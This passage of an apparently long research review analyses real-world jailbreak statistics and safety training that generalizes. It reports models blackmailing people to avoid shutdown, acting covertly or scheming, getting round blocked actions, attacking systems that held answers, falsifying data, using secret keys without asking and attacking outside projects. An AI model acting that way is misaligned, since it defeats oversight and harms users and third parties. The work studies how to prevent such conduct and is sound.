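Most of these measures correlated only weakly with one another, which supports using several, but some are hard to interpret. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) points out that compression ratios have no direct linguistic meaning and that readability differs from linguistic complexity. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) cites evidence that Flesch-Kincaid scores are unreliable even as a measure of text complexity.

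None of the twelve metrics measures how clever a prompt is. Creo and colleagues compare jailbreaking to robbing a bank, which one would expect to be more complicated than withdrawing money. But a robber's note to the cashier might well be shorter and plainer than a loan application, even if the robbery took a lot of planning.

### Cliff's delta and the size of the difference

To compare two types of conversation, Creo and colleagues calculated Cliff's delta, which measures how often a value from one group is higher than a value from the other:

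δ = (share of pairs in which the first is higher) − (share of pairs in which the second is higher)

Suppose three jailbreak messages have 10, 20 and 40 words, and three normal messages have 5, 15 and 30. Of the nine ways to pair a jailbreak message with a normal one, the jailbreak message is longer in six and shorter in three, so δ = 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to be higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap.

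Comparing three pairs of types on twelve measures gave 36 comparisons, with an average δ of 0.016. If there are no ties, this means that a value from one group is higher than a value from the other 50.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This average makes the differences look smaller than they were, because positive and negative values cancel out. The standard deviation was 0.085, so a typical comparison had a δ of about 0.09 in either direction. That corresponds to a 54% chance, which is still a small difference.

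Three comparisons passed the researchers' threshold of 0.15, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, the comparison that matters most here. Messages in successful jailbreaks tended to be longer (δ = 0.20), with less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and more repetition, as measured by compression (−0.16). A randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The differences in vocabulary and repetition may be by-products of length, because longer texts reuse common words and both measures fell with length in these data. Either way, people who got toxic replies tended to write longer messages, but not in more elaborate language.

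All the differences were statistically significant, with p-values close to zero. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same, so it depends on the sample size as well as the difference. With 100 messages in each group, a δ of 0.016 has a p-value of about 0.85, which is no evidence of a difference. With 80,000 in each group, roughly the scale of this analysis, the same δ has a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with very large samples, warns that p-values in such samples can lend support to results of no practical importance. Creo and colleagues rightly based their interpretation on δ instead.

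### What the toxicity scores miss

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its outcome, regardless of what the user intended. But their sorting rule also requires the user's text to be toxic, so a polite request that gets a toxic reply counts as normal.

The scores also measure toxicity, which is different from harm. For most of the datasets, they came from Detoxify, a tool trained on online comments. As Hanu explains in *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the people who labelled those comments called them toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Detoxify also tends to give text with swear words a high score, whatever the writer's tone or intent. A calm, technical request for help with a weapon could therefore get a low score, as could an answer in the same style, while a user and a model trading obscene jokes could count as a successful jailbreak.

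*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such tools miss in real messages to Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Its 10,166 messages included some that people had labelled as jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreak attempts. A model trained on online comments of the kind used for Detoxify caught 19.0% and 4.7%, respectively. The same kind of model caught 83.5% of the jailbreak attempts when trained on the chatbot messages instead, so the main problem was the training data.

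Tools of this kind can also miss harm in what a model writes. *They are uncultured* (2024) describes model-written conversations that expressed contempt for people because of their race or caste without using extreme words. Detoxify failed to flag most of them.

These omissions would have little effect on the measured difference between the two groups. If 5% of the normal conversations were really jailbreaks like the ones the tool detected, the measured δ would be only 5% too small. The larger problem is that the jailbreak group may leave out a whole kind of jailbreak. If people who want dangerous technical information write politely and in elaborate language, most of their conversations would be among the 2.1 million normal ones, too few to affect the averages.

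In WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues found that 88.51% of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual. The result for real jailbreaks is therefore probably mostly about people trying to get sexual content, and asking for that may require no special expertise.

Creo and colleagues also used different tools for different datasets, relying on OpenAI's labels for LMSYS-Chat-1M and Detoxify for most of the other datasets. In WildChat, both tools flagged only about 36% of the user messages that either one flagged. Detoxify flagged more user messages than OpenAI's tool did, but fewer of the model's replies. *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of conversations with five chatbots, shows the same pattern on most of its platforms. The same conversation could therefore count as a successful jailbreak in one dataset and an unsuccessful one in another.

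### Fewer toxic replies from June 2023

Creo and colleagues also tracked changes over time in WildChat, the only dataset with dates covering a long enough period. The complexity of users' messages barely changed (average δ = −0.025). The toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the last month. The researchers attribute the fall to model updates and conclude that assistants are becoming safer while users' attempts stay the same.

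An OpenAI update on 27 June 2023 is a plausible cause. Zhao, Ren and colleagues had already pointed to it to explain why the model's replies were toxic more often than users' messages in April and May, but less often after June. The update could have affected only the last four days of June, so if that month's average was already much lower, something else must have contributed. The mix of models also changed at about this time, because the WildChat team suspended its GPT-4 service from July to October for lack of money.

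Users' toxicity was also less stable than the researchers' summary suggests. Its average change was small (δ = −0.04), but the standard deviation was 0.18, so in at least one month it must have changed by nearly as much as the toxicity of the replies did in June. Because most of the flagged messages were sexual, a fall in toxic replies may show mainly that the models had become stricter about sexual content, so it is weak evidence about how they handle requests for dangerous technical help.

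### Whether ingenuity sets a limit

Creo and colleagues infer from these results that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, perhaps because of linguistic or cognitive limits. If this is right, developers can prepare for a fairly fixed range of attacks from the public. More complex attacks would then be likely to come from academic research, and Creo and colleagues warn that publishing them could be dangerous.

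The time series gives the inference some support. If users could easily write more complex prompts, one might expect them to do so once the models became stricter, but the average complexity of their messages stayed the same. However, that average covers all users, including the large majority who weren't trying to jailbreak anything, so it could stay constant even if a few determined users changed their methods. Casual users might also have given up.

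A simpler explanation is that people didn't need complex prompts. Three quarters of the WildChat conversations used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhao, Ren and colleagues found that seven popular jailbreak prompts drew flagged replies between 16% and 71% of the time. If simple prompts were enough, people's use of them doesn't show how well they could have written complex ones.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues also found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. Fewer than 1,300 users sent the seven popular ones a total of 9,845 times. The complexity of a copied prompt depends on who first wrote it and what people choose to share, so it is a poor measure of the ability of those who paste it. Copying still supports the researchers' warning about publication, because one effective prompt can reach many people who could not have written it.

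The comparison between the two DEF CON contests is also evidence against a fixed limit. It showed the largest differences between any datasets, including a δ of −0.45 for length. Creo and colleagues take this as evidence that users are much alike everywhere, because these differences arose within one community while differences between communities were mostly small. But people from the same community wrote very differently from one year to the next, perhaps because the contests set different tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's abilities determine the complexity of what they write.

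The researchers' last argument is that none of the measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They interpret this as a sign of natural limits. But many distributions with no upper limit are not power laws, and some of these measures could never follow one, such as vocabulary variety, which cannot exceed 1. The test also relied on p-values, which are a poor guide in samples this large.

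Even if most people write simple jailbreaks, a few may write complex ones. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, expects attacks to become more complex wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying. This is only a forecast, but such adversaries would barely affect an average over ordinary users.

### Why complex language can work and still be rare

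In laboratory tests, *InfoFlood* (2025) reports that very dense wording made four older models, including GPT-4o, less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, 2026) also reports that more complex requests succeeded more often across 15 open models.

This is compatible with the results from real conversations because a laboratory experiment measures how often dense wording succeeds when someone uses it, while the study of real conversations measures how often successful prompts are dense. The second figure also depends on how many people write densely.

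Suppose 1% of harmful requests use very dense wording and succeed 80% of the time, while the other 99% use plain wording and succeed 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, 8 dense ones and 198 plain ones succeed, so dense requests make up only about 4% of the successes. If 1% of normal messages are also dense and the groups are otherwise alike, δ for complexity would be about 0.03. Creo and colleagues would rightly call that negligible, even though dense wording made success four times as likely. Likewise, verse can weaken refusals even if hardly anyone outside a laboratory sends harmful requests as poems.

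The prompts people write could also change as models do. If developers train models to refuse plain requests more reliably, more of the requests that still succeed will take an unusual form, even if nobody becomes more ingenious. Conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot show whether this has happened.

Newer collections of real conversations exist, but they are not well suited to repeating the comparison on current models. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025 and includes GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Its public release contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, so it lacks the cases that Creo and colleagues counted as jailbreaks. *ShareChat* covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, but its average toxicity scores are low (0.0146 for ChatGPT), and these scores also miss harmful requests that are politely worded.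 Researchers would need judges that assess whether a reply gives harmful help, however polite it is. They would also need to count each copied prompt only once and compare requests on the same subject, so that differences between erotic stories and programming questions are not mistaken for differences in ingenuity.

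## Training meant to hold in unfamiliar situations

A developer can try to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations by training it on many cases like those it has failed on, or by teaching it rules and reasons that also apply to other cases. Comparing these approaches requires tests that are unlike the training, preferably ones the model doesn't recognise as tests.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

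Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2. They found that safety training had changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

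Training can make harmful replies rare by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens. Once a reply has opened with an apology, even a base model will usually continue it as a refusal, so changing the probabilities of later tokens would do little to make harmful replies rarer.

Suppose training raises the share of a model's replies that open with a refusal from 10% to 98%, and 90% of its other replies are harmful both before and after training. The rate of harmful replies falls from 81% to 1.8%. But if an unusual prompt always leads the model to open its reply in some other way, the rate rises to 90%.

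Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first trains the model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it learns to recover. The second, for developers who fine-tune a model further, limits how much the new training can change the first few tokens of a reply. It protects the existing shallow safeguard but doesn't extend it to later tokens.

Later training methods can affect tokens further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Across three models, staged training raised the average suppression of each token between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies from 3.3 to 9.0. It also made the models more robust to attacks that bypass the opening of a reply.

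A model may also recognise harm while writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the model's activations at that point. The activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the replies grew longer. The words of the reply itself gave a much weaker signal. Yin and colleagues' result for reasoning traces was similar in that their unsafe models also registered the harm without acting on it.

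The staged training was tested on requests from the same distribution as its training examples, so the results show that refusals can extend further into a reply, but not that they extend to new kinds of request. If a poem keeps a model from detecting that a request is harmful, training the model to recover partway through its reply may not help.

### Rules to reason about

In ordinary safety training, a model has to learn from examples what good replies have in common. In *deliberative alignment*, developers give it written rules and train it to cite and apply them in its reasoning trace before it acts. The model can then use a rule in a situation that resembles none of its training examples.

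OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe a joint experiment with o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, as a proxy for scheming. The written rules prohibited covert actions and required the model to refuse and report the problem if it could not comply. They explicitly covered unfamiliar situations.

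The training used a narrow set of situations in which a model had an incentive to break rules secretly. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different people had built independently with different methods. These covered sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, in settings from software engineering to game theory.

| Measure | Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
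|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Trace mentions being tested | o3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Trace mentions being tested | o4-mini | 0.9 | 5.5 |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in settings that the training had not covered. In the remaining failures, models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes reasoned about them but acted covertly anyway. Very occasionally, a model made up a new principle or badly misrepresented an existing one.

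The settings were new, but the rules explicitly prohibited the behaviour the tests measured. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a known rule in a new setting, which is where Zaremba and colleagues expected extra reasoning to help. It does not show that a model will behave well where no rule applies.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations resembling ordinary use. On an internal OpenAI test of whether ChatGPT misleads users, for example by claiming to have fixed code when it hasn't, the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the other tests because the method was different. It does not fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger. One possible reason is that the models recognised the more artificial situations as tests.

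### How much test awareness could explain

The researchers edited o3's reasoning traces to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being evaluated, and less often when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models noticing the tests more often after training.

The figures in the table give a rough upper limit on this effect. For o3, mentions of being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every additional mention had prevented a covert action, this would explain only about a sixth of the improvement. For o4-mini, it would explain at most 4.6 of the 8.4 points, or a little over half. The limit covers only awareness that a model writes down, and a model could also have behaved better because it recognised a test without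 mentioning it. The calculation also assumes that awareness had no greater effect after training than before.

Models' awareness of being evaluated also increases without safety training. In an experimental run that rewarded only capabilities, the share of traces that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Developers will find it harder to judge safety training from tests if this continues.

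Apollo Research also tested anti-scheming training on a model that already had an unwanted goal. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which also made it take more covert actions unrelated to that goal. The anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers probed further, they still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. They had not made the model resist the training, and a model that recognised its purpose might be harder to change.

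Finally, they gave the trained o4-mini more training on other skills, such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and it treated the rules slightly more like suggestions.

### Similar cases or reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on cases that resemble a test with training on the reasons for acting well. They wanted to stop Claude 4 models from blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did when acting as office assistants in fictional scenarios.

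They attribute the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the scenarios gave it tools, a goal and a chance to act on its own. Without relevant training, they suggest, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

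The main comparison used three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved:

| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
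| Similar scenarios, model also explains its ethical reasons | 29 | 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1 |

The 15% is surprising because every training example showed the model declining to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do. In many examples, it simply ignored the opportunity. To get replies with better reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, norms and human oversight, then removed those instructions before training on the replies. Training on replies that included reasons reduced misbehaviour far more than training on good behaviour alone.

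In the advice data, a user who could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking norms or avoiding oversight asked for help, and the model gave a careful answer. One user, in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid, wanted to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own, but training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that more closely resembled the test situations.

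The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct than the three scenarios. It scored ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios before release, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed. The released models differed in many other ways, though, so the smaller experiment is a cleaner comparison.

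### What made the advice work

The advice data differed from the test-like data in quality as well as subject. In the last step of preparing it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the reply to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions instead gave a rate of 2%, which was higher than with the full process but within the margin of error.

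So training on an unfamiliar task isn't enough, and most of the effect came from the content of the replies. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe rewriting the replies to the test-like scenarios in the same way, which might have greatly reduced the amount of data those scenarios needed too. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using well-reasoned replies than for choosing examples that look unlike the test.

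The advice was also closer to the test than its form suggests. The researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and had it pick out relevant principles from the constitution. They then built the dilemmas around those principles. The test situations were therefore new to the model, but they raised an ethical problem for which the researchers had deliberately prepared it.

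Another set of experiments is harder to explain this way. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them ordinary chat training. Although the stories didn't target blackmail and many were about everyday difficult conversations, training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The collection contained no chats for the model to imitate. It seems to have changed the model's predictions of how an AI character behaves, as the persona selection model would lead us to expect.

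This approach changes the character itself, whereas activation capping keeps a model close to its existing default while it runs. But the change was incomplete. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model might know how Claude should behave without consistently behaving that way.

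Small changes to the format of the training chats also helped. The researchers took ordinary chats containing harmful requests or jailbreak attempts and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model did not need, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Training on a mixture that included these chats improved behaviour in the three scenarios slightly faster than training on the plain chats alone. Some of the original failure evidently came from learning good behaviour in only one kind of setting.

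The gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless. Apollo Research found slight erosion after further training on capabilities, which is a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, as it might on impossible coding tasks.

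### Refusals and long conversations in the newest models

Most of the following results come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which tested their own latest models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs, but that it rarely refused harmless requests.

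In multi-turn conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health. As a coding agent without the usual additional safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which simulates thousands of scenarios. The model was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A model can thus get better at staying within limits while getting slightly worse at refusing, and a single score for "alignment"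 would hide the difference.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which automated attackers wrote the jailbreaks. One test used fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. The other used longer conversations, in which different attackers, also kept out of training, adapted to the model's replies. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. Results against unfamiliar attackers are better evidence of generalization than results on new prompts from a familiar one, although OpenAI built or chose all the attackers.

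OpenAI also created some tests of how models respond to restrictions after Astra's training had ended. In one, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model met a barrier such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

In a third test, the models attempted some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, and the researchers left a second copy of the answer in a system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training tasks to resemble this one. However, Astra often reasoned about whether the problem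 was deliberately impossible, so its restraint may have come partly from suspecting a test.

### Outside tests and real incidents

Two outside organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI's system card includes their findings. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's traces mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo Research does not consider the low rates of misconduct substantial evidence either way.

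The UK AI Security Institute found a clearer failure when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation that appeared to allow internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The more explicit instructions prevented nearly all the attacks, but Astra did not reliably infer the same limit without them. It often considered the possibility that nothing in the environment was real, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

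The attacks included writing malicious code for outside projects and inventing identities to deceive those projects' developers. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. Astra had no access to real systems, and other language models simulated the responses to its actions.

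OpenAI also found failures in simulated everyday work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from past use inside the company and had both Astra and Sol write the final turn of each. A monitor raised 34 flags for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%) for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures, such as the one with blocked actions, does not show that a model will respect every restriction in other settings.

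Real incidents raise a similar doubt about Anthropic's models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. A misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although their instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The incidents are therefore rare, but they show that a model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can be dangerous.

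### Firmer dispositions or a wider range of familiar cases

These results have two possible interpretations. Broader training may give a model firmer dispositions, because it learns why deception or blackmail is wrong and applies the reason wherever it is relevant. Or it may only add to the situations the model treats as familiar, leaving the model as unpredictable as before in all others. Both interpretations predict better results on new tests close to the training. As tests become less like the training, the improvement should shrink slowly under the first interpretation, but under the second it should disappear once the situations are unfamiliar.

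The advice and story experiments suggest that training made the models' dispositions firmer, because training without tools or blackmail changed what models did in scenarios with both. More familiarity with users' dilemmas probably wouldn't have this effect unless the model had learned something general. By contrast, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios corrected its behaviour in those scenarios but left more of the problem elsewhere.

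Other results fit the familiarity interpretation better. Adding unused tools to ordinary chats would have made little difference if the model had already held its values regardless of the setting. GPT-6 Astra respected a stated limit but often missed an implied one. The most successful training also addressed the kind of misconduct that the tests measured, either by prohibiting it in writing or by preparing the model for the underlying ethical problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may depend on context and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

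On balance, training on reasons seems to generalize further than training on similar cases alone, and to need less data. It is still unclear how far it generalizes, because researchers have mostly changed the setting of a dilemma rather than the form of the prompt itself. Neither the stress test nor the advice experiment included harmful requests in verse, requests preceded by 40,000 tokens of puzzles, or long conversations about the model's consciousness.

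Galisai and colleagues' tests of requests rewritten in literary styles offer an indirect check on the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic has used in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which came before the change. The newer models are also larger and differ in other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement. Both still gave some harmful answers. A model that had fully learned to refuse harmful requests for the right reasons should not answer them just because the style has changed.
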